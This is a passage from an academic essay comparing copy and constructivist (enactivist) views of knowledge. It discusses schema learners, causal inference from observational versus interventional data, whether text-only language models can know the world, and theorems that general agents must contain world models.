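Hadfi compared this agent with a conventional reinforcement learner in a foraging task. With the shortest planning range, the enactive agent scored 50 to 60, while the conventional one scored about 20. With longer ranges, the enactive agent did worse because it got stuck in long routines. These scores are weak evidence about which way of treating input is better, because the agents had different goals. The conventional agent received rewards for reaching food, while the enactive agent received +10 for each successful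 step, −1 for each failed one and −0.3 for each turn, so it found food only because it kept walking.

The contrast also weakens when the conventional agent can't observe everything, because it then has to work out the state of the world partly from the results of its own actions. Holmes and Isbell discuss predictive state representations, which define the state as the probabilities of certain observations if the agent took certain actions. They cite a result that linear versions are at least as general and compact as standard models with hidden states. If so, treating input as the result of an experiment doesn't limit what an agent can predict. The difference is that someone must define the states for an agent that reads them off, whereas a schema learner needs only its own actions and sensations.

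### Four senses of "action-linked"

All these accounts link knowledge to action, but not all in the same way. In the example of the ball under the sofa, a child might have learned where the ball is by reaching for it (origin). The knowledge itself might be that reaching under the sofa would produce the ball (content). It might guide where the child reaches next (use). It might also matter to the child's survival, though that is more plausible for knowledge about food (stakes).

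These come apart in fairly ordinary cases.

| | Origin | Content | Use | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | no | no | yes | no |
| Printed map | no | no | only by its reader | no |
| Chess engine with programmed rules | no | yes | yes | no |
| Person who knows a city from a guidebook | not in that city | partly | not before visiting | yes, as a living being |
| Ramstad's program | yes | yes | no | no |

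A simple thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold, so its internal state guides what it does. But nothing in it encodes that heating will warm the room. If you wired it to a cooler, it would keep cooling a cold room without detecting the error. So on all of these accounts, a state that guides action but encodes nothing about the action's effects does not count as knowledge.

Piaget's chapter mentions a town map as an example of a schema, meaning a simplified image, as opposed to a scheme. (Drescher's schemas are closer to Piaget's schemes.) The map has no content about action, although a reader can work out from it that walking north from the station leads to the river. If we counted everything a reader could derive, every accurate description would be about the results of acting. Content about action therefore has to mean that the system itself encodes what its own acts would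 do.

The chess engine is a problem for the view that knowledge must be acquired through action. It chooses a move by working out the position that each possible move would produce, but it can do this only because programmers wrote in the rules. Another engine could learn the same rules by trying moves and getting feedback on which are legal. On that view, only the second engine has knowledge, even if the two play identically. Bickhard found a very similar conclusion about the two lions unacceptable in Millikan's theory.

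The guidebook reader is a harder case still, because most people would say that someone who has studied a good guidebook knows where the cathedral is. A constructivist can reasonably reply that the reader understands "turn left at the bridge" only through schemes built by walking around other places. But then particular facts can come from text, and the claim about action covers only what the reader needed beforehand.

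Ramstad's program has the opposite combination. It learned from its own actions, but what it learned never influenced what it did, because it chose its actions at random and Ramstad left out the parts of Drescher's design that pursue goals. A recording of another robot making the same random moves would have taught it the same things. Holmes and Isbell did train a schema learner on recordings, of nine Japanese speakers saying the vowels "ae". They labelled the halves of each utterance as the actions of saying "a" and saying "e", and had the program predict the sound. Although the program never spoke, after training it was wrong 1.6% of the time, compared with 30.3% for a baseline that always predicted no change. So even a learning method designed on constructivist principles can learn about actions without performing them.

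### Which account needs which sense

Piaget's argument is mainly about the origin of knowledge, or how children come to have it. For infants, it is also about the content of knowledge, since their judgments are about what they can do with things. Drescher's program follows him in this. *Genetic AI*, an early paper by Drescher, describes constructivism as the view that each individual constructs even the concept of a physical object afresh.

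Von Glasersfeld's view depends mostly on how knowledge is used. A theory has to serve our purposes, but it can be about planets that nobody will ever move, and it survives or fails only metaphorically. O'Regan and Noë's view depends on both the content of knowledge and its use, because perceivers must have a practical grasp of how stimulation would change if they moved. In principle, perceivers could be born with that grasp.

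Bickhard also requires content and use. He explicitly denies that a system's history determines whether something has a function for it now, so he doesn't require origin, but he does require stakes, in a sense broad enough to apply to a candle flame. Varela, Thompson and Rosch require origin because they define cognition partly by a history of actions, and later enactivists add a stricter version of stakes.

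Experiments can bear on three of the four links between knowledge and action. To test origin, you can give two learners the same experience, let only one of them control it, and compare what they learn. To test content, you can check whether a system correctly predicts the results of actions it has never observed. To test use, you can change an internal state and watch what the system does, as Karvonen did by deleting a pawn. These experiments can show whether a link affects what a system can do, but they can't settle whether it is necessary for knowledge, which depends partly on what we want "knowledge" to mean.

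Stakes is different because enactivists define it in terms of self-maintenance. Bickhard quotes Hanne De Jaegher and Ezequiel Di Paolo's definition of an autonomous system as a set of processes that sustain their own identity under precarious conditions. Each process depends on others in the network, and without the network they would run down. A robot that drives itself to its charger comes close to meeting this definition. Its program runs only while the battery has charge, and the battery gets charged only because the program runs. But the robot's motors and chips would last for years switched off, whereas a cell that stops maintaining itself falls apart. Whether the robot qualifies therefore depends on how much of itself a system has to sustain.

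Some enactivists hold that a system must produce and maintain its own body to be capable of cognition, which excludes almost every artificial system in advance. If only living things can have cognition by definition, then nothing a non-living system did in an experiment could count as evidence that it had any. A researcher could still investigate a weaker version of the requirement, for instance by giving some agents an energy level that they have to maintain and seeing whether they learn differently from agents without one.

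## Whether a model trained only on text lacks an action loop

A text-only model has never acted and observed the result. How much this matters depends on what the model misses and whether text written by people who do act can supply it.

### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, granted that language models have "instrumental knowledge", which they defined as the ability to answer a wide enough range of prompts with replies that are mostly true and relevant. They suggested that a model does this by inferring the task from the text. The abbreviation "TL;DR", for example, indicates that a summary comes next.

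Ordinary human knowledge, which they call "worldly knowledge", takes more than this. People who know that it's easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball rely on a mental model of how objects move, and the structure of that model matches the causal structure of the physical world. This view is close to the copy view, except that the model shares the world's structure rather than resembling it.

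Yildirim and Paul asked OpenAI's GPT-4 the question about the ball and the box ten times, and it answered correctly every time. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it wrongly answered in eight of ten tries that balancing the cube on the sphere is easier. Since the physics was the same, they suggested that the model might be comparing how plausible the phrases were, which works less well for rarer phrases. Two prompts to a 2023 model don't establish much about language models in general, but they illustrate the distinction.

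Yildirim and Paul suggest that learning to predict words could produce knowledge of the world through compression. A network has too few weights to memorise its training text, so it has to find regularities in it, and one compact way to predict what people write about falling objects is to model how objects fall. They called this "a leap of faith", since there are many other ways to compress the same text. They found the Othello network encouraging, but Othello has a small board with a token for every square, and the network trained on more than a million examples. They expected a model trained on ordinary text to acquire only as much of the world's causal structure as is useful for its common prediction tasks. For example, a rough model of liquids is enough to predict whether a spill will run left or right, but not its exact path.

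Goddu, Noë and Thompson replied in 2024, in *LLMs don’t know anything*, that no amount of prediction would give a model knowledge of the world. Suppose you see coloured lights on a wall, repeating in the order green, yellow, red. You can predict that green comes after red, but you may not know that a traffic light outside produces the colours, or what would change them. If you wanted the lights to stop, you couldn't learn from the sequence that drawing the curtains would work. Goddu and colleagues argue that knowledge of the world requires a grasp of what it is to make something happen, which observation alone can't provide.

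They also objected that language models are tools. A map doesn't know the way home and an abacus isn't good at arithmetic, because only their users have destinations to reach or debts to pay. On this view, language models carry out our tasks and have none of their own.

This is too strict a test for knowledge, since an employee who works only on assigned tasks still knows things. The comparison with maps also fits today's agents badly. But these agents have had training beyond text, so they don't help defend text-only models against the argument about traffic lights.

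Part of the dispute is about the word "instrumental". Goddu and colleagues point out that psychologists already use it for what an animal learns about the results of its own actions, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food. That usage excludes prediction. In the published version of their article, Yildirim and Paul (2024) define instrumental knowledge as "knowledge gained by using next-word generation as an instrument". This partly answers the objection, because it doesn't imply that a model with such knowledge understands causes. They had left open whether the model also has worldly knowledge.

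Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and takes over one side of the conversation. It can manage small talk, but when an islander asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it can't help, because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks. The story is persuasive partly because two islanders' messages would contain so little about bears. It's much less obvious what an octopus could work out from most of what people have written about bears.

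### Seeing a driver brake and making a driver brake

To make the argument about traffic lights exact, suppose somebody logs 100 drives, and a hazard, such as a deer on the road, appears in 20 of them. The driver usually brakes for a hazard and occasionally brakes for no good reason.

| | Drives | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, driver brakes | 18 | 6 |
| Hazard, driver doesn't brake | 2 | 2 |
| Clear road, driver brakes | 8 | 0 |
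| Clear road, driver doesn't brake | 72 | 0 |

Suppose the log leaves out the hazards and records only whether the driver braked and whether the car crashed. The driver braked in 26 drives and crashed in 6 of them (23%). Of the 74 drives without braking, 2 (3%) ended in a crash. A network that learned this log perfectly would predict crashes very well, but anyone who used its predictions to decide whether to brake would stop braking.

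To find out what braking does, we have to ask what would happen if something outside the example set the brakes, whether or not there was a hazard. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(brake). Hazards would still appear in 20% of drives, so we weight the crash rates by that figure:

P(crash | do(brake)) = 0.2 × 6/18 + 0.8 × 0/8 ≈ 7%

P(crash | do(not brake)) = 0.2 × 2/2 + 0.8 × 0/72 = 20%

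Braking cuts the risk of a crash by two thirds, but in the log, crashes are about eight times as common with braking as without it (23% versus 3%), because the hazard causes both the braking and the crashes. A longer log wouldn't help, since a million similar drives would only make those two percentages more precise. Goddu and colleagues are right on this point.

But if the log includes the hazards, a network can learn that when a deer is on the road, drivers who brake crash 33% of the time and drivers who don't brake crash every time. On a clear road, nobody crashes either way. The reversal disappears, and as long as nothing else affects both braking and crashing, these predictions are also correct for a driver who is deciding what to do. In general, once you know the hidden cause, observing an action and intervening to produce it lead to the same prediction (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues,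 2021, *Shaking the foundations*).

Even the full table doesn't show which events cause which. If it recorded skids instead of hazards, and braking on an icy road usually caused the skids, all the numbers could stay the same. But making people brake would then produce crashes in 23% of drives, and stopping them from braking would reduce that to 3%. The same 100 records support opposite advice, depending on whether the event in the second column comes before or after the braking. Ortega and colleagues stress that nobody can work out the effect of an intervention without knowing the causal structure.

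Ordinary language usually supplies that structure. People write "a deer ran out, so I braked" or "I braked and the car skidded", and the order of events and the word "so" give information that the counts alone lack. The lights on the wall come with no such commentary. Text can be wrong about causes, though, and a network has to learn what words like "so" and "because" indicate before it can benefit from them.

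Acting doesn't solve the problem by itself either. The driver acted on all 100 drives, but a driver who remembered only the braking and the crashes would arrive at the same misleading figures as the network. To get the right ones, the driver would need either to remember the hazards or to brake at random for a while. A passenger who took notes could learn just as much from watching. The learner needs data in which the reasons for an action are visible or the action doesn't depend on them, but it doesn't need to be the one who acts.

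### Text as a record of other people's actions

Much of what people write describes things they did and what happened next. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue that critics have confused passive data with observational data. The results of an experiment are still experimental data when you read about them instead of running the experiment yourself, and the same is true for a language model trained on the report.

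They tested how far this goes by training a network to imitate an expert. Each episode had five variables, A to E, with new causal links between them. The expert first set each variable in turn and watched what happened to the others, then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention. The network learned only by predicting the expert's actions.

In the training episodes, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test, the network chose its own actions in episodes where E depended most strongly on D, and it still earned close to the maximum reward. Lampinen and colleagues found that its choices matched the expert's strategy more closely than they matched any of four simpler strategies, two of which used only correlations between the variables. So the network had learned how to find out which variables affect which, rather than just memorising the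 answers.

A follow-up with ten variables tested whether the network could also choose its experiments. In each episode, only five variables mattered, and a cue identified them. The expert experimented only on those five. The network soon did the same for combinations of variables that it had never seen the expert test.

Lampinen and colleagues then tested a real text-only model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, on a task described in words. Objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and in each episode one of these features secretly determined which object earned a reward. The model could alter an object to make it the odd one out in, say, colour, then see whether choosing it earned a reward. At the end it had to choose among objects that were each unusual in a different way. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the three features ever determined the reward.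 Chinchilla could handle episodes in which the third feature did, but only if the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

These results count against the claim that prediction can never support knowledge of how to intervene. The evidence is limited, because the causal structures were small and the team selected the prompts that worked best on the two familiar features. The learners also still needed an action loop during the test. They had acquired a strategy for experimenting without running any experiments themselves, but they had to act to discover what caused what in a new episode.

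Explanations also helped the networks resolve an ambiguity that the rest of their experience left open, much as the word "so" does for the braking log. In one set of training episodes, the rewarded object was unusual in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards couldn't show which feature counted. When these unusual features no longer occurred together in one object, networks that had also learned to predict explanations about shape chose by shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose by texture.

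Goddu and colleagues could say that the network borrows all of this from people who intervened and wrote down the results, including a distinction between doing and seeing that it could never have drawn for itself. That's probably true of the text, but people inherit a great deal too. The developmental evidence that Goddu and colleagues cite even traces children's concept of a cause to their experience of their own *and other people's* goal-directed actions. If watching others helps children understand causes, it's hard to rule out in advance that reading about others could help a model in a similar way.

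Research on colour in people born blind suggests how much language can convey. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Judy Kim and colleagues found that blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to name yellow as the colour of a banana, but reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups expected two bananas or two stop signs to share a colour more often than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. They also drew similar conclusions about invented objects. The blind participants seem to have learned something closer to a theory of colour than a list of facts from conversation.

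This is good evidence that people can understand a property without perceiving it, but it doesn't show that language would be enough for a learner with no other experience. Someone born blind has handled bananas, wanted them, and spent a lifetime dealing with people who use colour for a purpose. A text-only model has to learn about all of that from text too.

### When a model's output becomes its input

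After training, a text-only model does have a kind of loop when it generates text, because each token it produces enters its context and affects what it produces next. But its training can leave it badly prepared for this, because every action in the training text was someone else's.

Ortega and colleagues explain the problem with a game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results. The records don't mention what the expert knew. The model then plays the game itself:

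1. It has no information about the prize, so it picks each box with probability ½, as the records suggest.
2. Suppose it picks box 1. In the records, whenever someone opened box 1, the prize was in it.
3. Treating its own choice as it would treat the expert's, the model concludes that the prize is in box 1.
4. It predicts with certainty that it will win, although its real chance is still ½.

Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion and write that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects." The expert's choice is evidence about where the prize is because the prize's location caused it. The location did not cause the model's choice, so that choice should not change the model's beliefs about the boxes.

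The same thing would happen to a model that had learned from the braking log, with no record of the hazards, and was then put in charge of the brakes. It would treat its own decision not to brake as evidence that the road was clear, and so estimate the risk of a crash at 3% when the true risk was 20%. The model would be failing to distinguish doing from seeing, a distinction that Goddu and colleagues say a predictor can't grasp.

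Ortega and colleagues show that a model can avoid this failure by treating its own actions as interventions, and that supervised training can teach it to do so. However, as Lampinen and colleagues point out, this method needs an expert who is available during training, so a fixed collection of text isn't enough. The problem also shrinks when the observations reveal what the expert knew, which may be why the imitators in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments did so well. The expert they imitated began each episode by experimenting in full view of the network, so by the time the expert pursued a goal, the network had seen the evidence behind the expert's choice.

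Whether a text-only model can learn to act from records of action depends heavily on what the records include. A lab notebook that sets out each test and its result is good training material, but a record of confident decisions could mislead the model if it omits the private information behind them. The internet contains plenty of both, and nobody can tell from the training objective alone which has more influence on a particular model. Most deployed systems have also had some training on their own actions, which gives them another chance to correct mistakes learned from misleading records.

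### Disagreements among enactivists

Enactivists think that even a model that never confused intervening with observing might not be the kind of thing that can know anything. They disagree about how to interpret its abilities.

In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) deny that language models are linguistic agents in the way people are. They think claims to the contrary assume that a language is a complete thing one could model and that data can capture everything essential about it. On their enactive account, language is something people do together, and it requires a body, participation in a shared activity, and precariousness, meaning that the participants have something at risk. The simplest genuine case is therefore more like playing with a baby who can't yet talk than like producing grammatical sentences. They compare language models to airliners, which are impressive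 machines but don't help us much in understanding how hummingbirds fly.

That comparison can also support the other side, since airliners do fly. Birhane and McGann's argument is about whether models take part in language as people do, and a model that doesn't could still have accurate knowledge of what brakes do. Their requirement of precariousness concerns what the earlier discussion called stakes, so giving a model an action loop wouldn't satisfy it.

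Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, also conclude that language models aren't autonomous agents, but they object to dismissing the models as mere statistical machinery. They require an agent to be a product of its own activity, to generate its own norms or goals, and to be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. They find that language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third. They describe a system like ChatGPT as an "interlocutor automaton", a talking library that has no purposes but can carry out tasks whose structure comes from human purposes. They also think that people who work with such a system can form intentions partly through it, which goes beyond using it as a tool.

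Their first condition is the most relevant to action loops, because they say that a language model isn't even directly affected by its own activity. This is right for a text-only model during pretraining. It's harder to defend for a model that has gone through reinforcement learning, where the results of its actions change its weights. The systems people now use are therefore affected by their own activity, but they don't produce themselves as a living cell does, because developers still design and run the training.

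Tom Froese, who also works in the enactive tradition, thinks the theory itself has to change. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* notes that language models now have a degree of linguistic competence that enactivists long considered impossible without sense-making. Froese argues that either the models are sense-makers without a living body, or this competence never required sense-making. He chooses the first option and proposes that language models are a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker, with a form of embodiment that depends on technology. He argues that the second option threatens the enactivist claim that human cognition is bound up with lived experience.

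Froese is right that enactivists can't keep both the old prediction and the old theory, but the second option seems less damaging than he suggests. People might rely on lived experience to hold a conversation even if a machine can do it some other way, just as birds need to flap their wings to fly but airliners don't. Enactivists who choose this option can keep their account of human beings, but they would have to find a sign of sense-making other than fluent conversation.

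## Where the two views predict different results

The copy view and the constructivist view differ on what makes an internal state count as knowledge. They may still predict the same internal states in a successful system, and in that case no probe could show which view is right. To design a useful experiment, we first need to know when their predictions differ.

### When no difference can appear

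In a hypothetical experiment, a counter sits on a line of five positions, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The token L moves it one step left, R moves it one step right, and "stay" leaves it where it is. L is illegal at position 1, and R is illegal at position 5. Every training text starts with the counter at position 3 and continues with legal tokens picked at random. A network learns from these texts alone to predict the next token.

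| Position | Legal next tokens | Is L, L legal? | Is R, R legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay, R | no | yes |
| 2 | L, stay, R | no | yes |
| 3 | L, stay, R | yes | yes |
| 4 | L, stay, R | yes | no |
| 5 | L, stay | yes | no |

To predict the next token, the network only has to distinguish between {1}, {2, 3, 4} and {5}. Positions 2, 3 and 4 allow the same tokens with the same probabilities, so the network can merge them without predicting less accurately. This is next-token coarsening, which groups all states that allow the same next tokens. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a bias towards it in networks trained on lattice problems and Othello games.

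Looking two tokens ahead separates all five positions. The sequence L, L is illegal at position 2 but legal at 3 and 4, and the sequence R, R is illegal at 4 but legal at 3. Longer lines require looking further ahead, and telling apart the two middle positions on a line of 100 takes 50 tokens.

Even a next-token predictor can't ignore the counter's exact position. If it tracked only that the counter was somewhere in the middle, it couldn't predict whether another R would bring the counter to the right-hand end. But a language model can use all the preceding text at every token, so it could count the moves in its middle layers and pass only the group to its last layers.

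A learner that stores a faithful copy of the counter's position needs five states. So does one that has to predict long stretches of text, and so does one that has to move the counter to whichever position somebody names. This last learner can't merge positions 2 and 3, for example, because position 5 is three moves from position 2 but only two from position 3. A probe would find the same five states in each learner, and both views could explain them. The states are knowledge on the copy view because they match the counter's position, and on the constructivist view because they indicate what will follow from each move.

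In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves a general result of this kind. An agent carries some memory of what it has done and observed, and has to bet on whether a given sequence of actions will produce a given observation. Suppose its memory is in the same state at position 2 as at position 4, and the bet is on whether two moves left would run into the wall. They would at 2 but not at 4, yet the agent has to bet the same way at both, so it wins only half of these bets if the positions are equally likely. An agent that does well enough on average must therefore have different memory states for situations that call for opposite, confident bets. If two agents do well on the same tests and neither keeps any further distinctions, their memory states correspond one to one, whatever their designs.

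This correspondence covers only which situations the agents tell apart. One agent might arrange its five states in a row while the other scatters them, since the arrangement doesn't affect the bets. The result also requires both agents to face the same tests, and Nayebi notes that no such theorem can guarantee that an agent distinguishes states its goals never test. The two views can therefore make different predictions about how a system arranges its states, or about cases where the world, the text and the system's tasks call for different distinctions.

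### Why agents with many goals need a transition model

Some researchers have doubted that a successful agent needs an internal model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes his view as the claim that all intelligent behaviour can come from agents that keep perceiving and acting, without explicit representations of their surroundings.

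The cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby had argued the opposite in 1970, in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. Their proof supports a much weaker claim than the title. According to Richens and colleagues, it shows that under strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby counted this as a model, even though the regulator could respond to every state in the same way.

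Richens and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion by demanding more of the agent. They assume a finite set of states, each reachable from every other, with transition probabilities that don't change. The agent sees which state it is in. Its goals are sequences of subgoals, such as "reach position 5, then return to position 3", or a choice between several sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. If the agent does well enough on all goals up to depth n, then anyone who can give it goals and watch its choices can work out the transition probabilities, with an error of at most:

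|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

P is the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and P̂ is the estimate of P from the agent's choices. The failure rate δ is relative to the best possible agent, so an agent with δ = 0.2 achieves every goal at least 80% as often as the best possible one.

Suppose R moves the counter from position 2 to position 3 only half the time and otherwise leaves it where it was, so P = 0.5. For a perfect agent (δ = 0) with goals up to depth 51, the error in the estimate of P is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1, so the estimate lies between 0.4 and 0.6. For an agent that succeeds only a quarter as often as the best one (δ = 0.75), the error is at most 0.2.

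Accuracy improves slowly with goal depth, though. Reducing the perfect agent's bound to 0.01 would take goals of depth 5,001. The bound is also weak for rare events. If R worked only 1% of the time, an estimate from the perfect agent with depth-51 goals could be wrong by 0.02, which is twice the true probability.

The proof relies on the fact that an agent's choice between two ways of reaching a goal shows which is more likely to work. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives a small example. Five states lie in a row, moves sometimes fail, and stepping off either end takes the agent back to the middle. The goal is to reach either end and then get to the middle on the next move. If a perfect agent heads left, moves to the left must work at least as often as moves to the right.

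Richens and colleagues use a series of such choices to estimate a single probability. For R at position 2, it goes like this:

1. Offer the agent a goal it can achieve in two ways. Either way, it must go to position 2 and try R there 25 times, returning after each attempt.
2. If its very first move is R, it achieves the goal when at most k of the 25 attempts succeed. If its first move is L, it achieves the goal when more than k succeed.
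3. Start with k = 0 and raise it one step at a time. The agent begins by choosing "more than k" and at some point switches to "at most k".
4. A perfect agent switches at the median number of successes. If R works 80% of the time, that happens at k = 20, and 20/25 gives back the probability of 0.8.

Each attempt involves two subgoals, and the first move adds one more, so 25 attempts make a goal of depth 51.

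An agent whose goals all end with its next move doesn't need a transition model. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work. L could be the best way to reach position 2 whether it works 90% of the time or 2% of the time, as long as every other action works less often. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a perfect one-step agent can't be used to bound any transition probability. Brooks was therefore right about agents of this kind. They resemble the network that looks one token ahead, which can merge positions 2, 3 and 4.

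Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their procedure in an environment with 20 states and five actions, using agents that had learned from sequences of random moves. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the extracted probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 moves and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. The procedure worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which the theorem's assumptions rule out. But these agents planned with an explicit transition model, so the experiment doesn't show that agents built without such a model would form one. And because their training moves were random, they could have learned as much from a recording of those moves and their results, as could Ramstad's program.

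### What the theorem concedes to each view

The theorem answers part of von Glasersfeld's argument that many other theories might have worked as well as a successful one. If an agent has enough varied goals, few other theories would have worked. The probabilities extracted from any agent that meets the theorem's conditions must differ from the real ones by no more than the bound, so those extracted from two such agents can differ from each other by at most twice the bound. This is close to what the copy view predicts.

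However, these agents match a set of facts about what each action leads to, and Drescher and Bickhard describe basic knowledge the same way, as schemas and anticipations. The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the states from the start, so a radical constructivist can reply that dividing experience into states was the difficult part.

The theorem supports neither side on the question of origin. The procedure uses only the agent's choices, so it works whether the agent learned by acting, learned from text or came with the rules built in. The theorem can't show whether training on text would produce a successful agent, because it assumes the agent already succeeds.

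Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy encodes a model. They don't prove that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no "deeper epistemological claims" about what the agent knows. The model also doesn't include every causal fact. If two parts of the same state always change together, an agent can predict both without knowing which one causes the other. In earlier work, Richens and Everitt showed that an agent does need a causal model if it must adapt to a wide range of changes in its environment.

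A later theorem makes the required match depend on what the agent can do. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent's affordances, the actions that reliably have their intended result in a given state. For example, a robot hand can pick up a block next to it but not one across the room. An agent that plans well with its afforded actions must encode an accurate transition model of those actions, but the theorem doesn't require an accurate model of any others. On this result, two agents with different bodies could succeed in the same room with different partial models of it, both accurate, because each model would have to cover only the actions its agent can reliably perform.

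### When the agent can't see which state it is in

Richens and colleagues left open the case of agents that can't see everything. Cifuentes extends their theorem to agents that see their state imperfectly or not at all, and that may choose at random. The result requires the agent's failure rate to be below one half, because an agent that only had to do half as well as the best agent could choose its first move by coin toss and reveal nothing.

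This result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals carry no penalty for being slow. Suppose the agent can't see where the counter is. If it keeps moving at random, it will eventually try R at position 2 as many times as the goal requires. It only needs to know how often R works, so that it can choose the right first move.

The goals are about real positions, which the agent can't observe, so someone else has to judge whether it has succeeded. Cifuentes points out that the agent could achieve a goal without knowing that it had. If the goals were only about what the agent observes, a perfect agent might not need to know the underlying world at all.

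I think this is a real concession to constructivists. Bickhard mainly demanded that a system be able to detect its own errors, but this theorem guarantees a match with hidden states only when an outsider detects the errors.

Nayebi instead states the tests in terms of observations. A successful agent must then encode enough to predict what it would observe after various sequences of actions. Suppose the agent feels a bump when it runs into a wall but otherwise can't tell where it is. The five positions still differ, because each is a different number of left moves from a bump. But the agent would have no reason to represent a coin under the floor that no action could reveal.

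Simple bets of this kind show only whether an outcome is more likely than not. To recover the actual probabilities, Nayebi has the agent choose between each bet and lotteries with known odds. The result is a set of conditional predictions of the form "if I did this, I would probably observe that". This is very close to how a constructivist would describe a representation's content, although the predictions still have to be accurate.

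In most of these theorems, an outsider finds the model by giving the agent different tasks and comparing its responses. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) removes the label that tells the agent which task it faces. The agent has only its own history of actions and observations, so whatever it knows about its world has to be in its memory. This agent is closer to the learner Piaget described, which has to work out its situation from its experience.

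### When an observer supplies the model

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) agree that every good regulator has a model, but they think the model belongs as much to the observer as to the agent. They also correct Conant and Ashby, whose proof covers only regulators that aren't "unnecessarily complex".

Their own theorem applies to any agent that can keep things within acceptable bounds, such as a thermostat keeping a room warm or an animal regulating its own temperature. An observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. The interpretation works as follows:

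1. The observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state are acceptable.
2. The observer picks a set of acceptable combinations that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it.
3. For each internal state of the agent, the observer looks up which environment states occur with it in that set. The agent counts as believing that the environment is in one of those.

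Suppose the task is to keep the counter away from both ends of the line, and the agent has only one internal state and always plays "stay". If the counter starts at position 3, the agent succeeds forever. An observer who picks the set {3} will say the agent believes the counter is at position 3. Another observer could pick {2, 3, 4} and say it has the vaguer belief that the counter isn't at either end. Both interpretations are valid, and nothing about the agent makes one better than the other.

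Virgo and colleagues make the same point with a doorstop, which does its job just by being there. Their theorem allows us to attribute a model to the doorstop, but the model is trivial because the doorstop's supposed beliefs never change. Attributing a model to a detective describes something real about how the detective solves the case, because the detective's beliefs change as each clue rules out a suspect. Virgo and colleagues therefore don't accept Conant and Ashby's advice that anyone designing a regulator should begin by building a model.

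The apparent contradiction between this theorem and Richens and colleagues' result comes from their very different requirements. A doorstop has one easy task and can't pursue another when somebody asks. An agent that meets Richens and colleagues' conditions can pursue a huge range of goals, which leaves an observer much less freedom. Once the states, actions and goals are fixed, any two people who run the procedure on the same agent will get the same probabilities. The observer still has to choose the states and goals and decide what counts as the agent.

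Virgo and colleagues' result gives reason to doubt that successful behaviour is evidence of an inner copy, since a doorstop does its job without containing one. It also fits Bickhard's complaint that an encoding means something only to its interpreter. But the result complicates the position of enactivists who reject internal models, because the theorem implies that an organism that regulates only its own body can still be interpreted as having a model of its surroundings. Virgo and colleagues connect their work to the enactive idea of sense-making, and they deny that such interpretations are arbitrary, since the patterns in behaviour that make them possible are real. On this account, describing an animal in terms of its dynamics and describing it in terms of a model needn't be rival theories.

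### Four questions on which the views differ

Both views are about what knowledge is, so neither predicts an experiment's result without a further claim about learning. A natural claim to add to the copy view is that training makes a system's states match whatever its data reveal about the world, and that nothing else about the training matters. For the constructivist view, the natural claim is that a system's actions and their results determine the form of its states.

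Most of the constructivist predictions below are derived from accounts of how people and animals learn. The last column gives the source of each prediction.

| Question | Copy view | Constructivist view | Status of the constructivist prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the internal geometry follow the world, the text or the available actions? | The world | The actions | Derived from Piaget's account of how children construct space |
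| Which differences does the system keep? | Those its data reveal, useful or not | Those that change the results of its actions | Derived from Bickhard's account of anticipation |
| Does control matter when the data are matched? | No | Yes | Implied by O'Regan and Noë for perception; derived for other knowledge |
| Can the system find out what no record told it? | If its model is good enough, however it learned | Only if it has learned by acting | Derived from Goddu and colleagues' claim that observation alone can't teach what it is to make something happen |

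**Geometry.** The plain five-position line can't distinguish the two views, because neighbouring positions are also one move apart and allow similar continuations. A better test would use places where physical distance, ease of travel and association in text differ. Imagine two villages on opposite sides of a gorge, one kilometre apart but four hours by road. One shares its name with a distant port, so writers often mention the two together. If a system's internal distances match physical distance, the villages will be close together. If they reflect the actions available to a traveller, the villages will be far apart. If they reflect the text, the village that shares the port's name will be closest to the port.

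It would count against the copy view if a system's internal distances followed road times or shared mentions even though its data also made the map clear. It would count against the constructivist view if a system that had learned by travelling these roads still placed the villages one kilometre apart. Distances that followed shared mentions in a system trained by travelling would fit neither view. Travel times are facts about the world too, so defenders of the copy view have to say in advance which relations they expect the system to copy. Otherwise, they could count almost any orderly arrangement as a success.

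To test which differences a system keeps, we could add a lamp to the line. Each text would begin with the lamp's colour, red or blue, which would never affect a later token or the result of a move. A faithful copy would include the colour. A system that keeps only what affects its actions would drop it, but would distinguish positions 2, 3 and 4 once it had to move the counter to a target.

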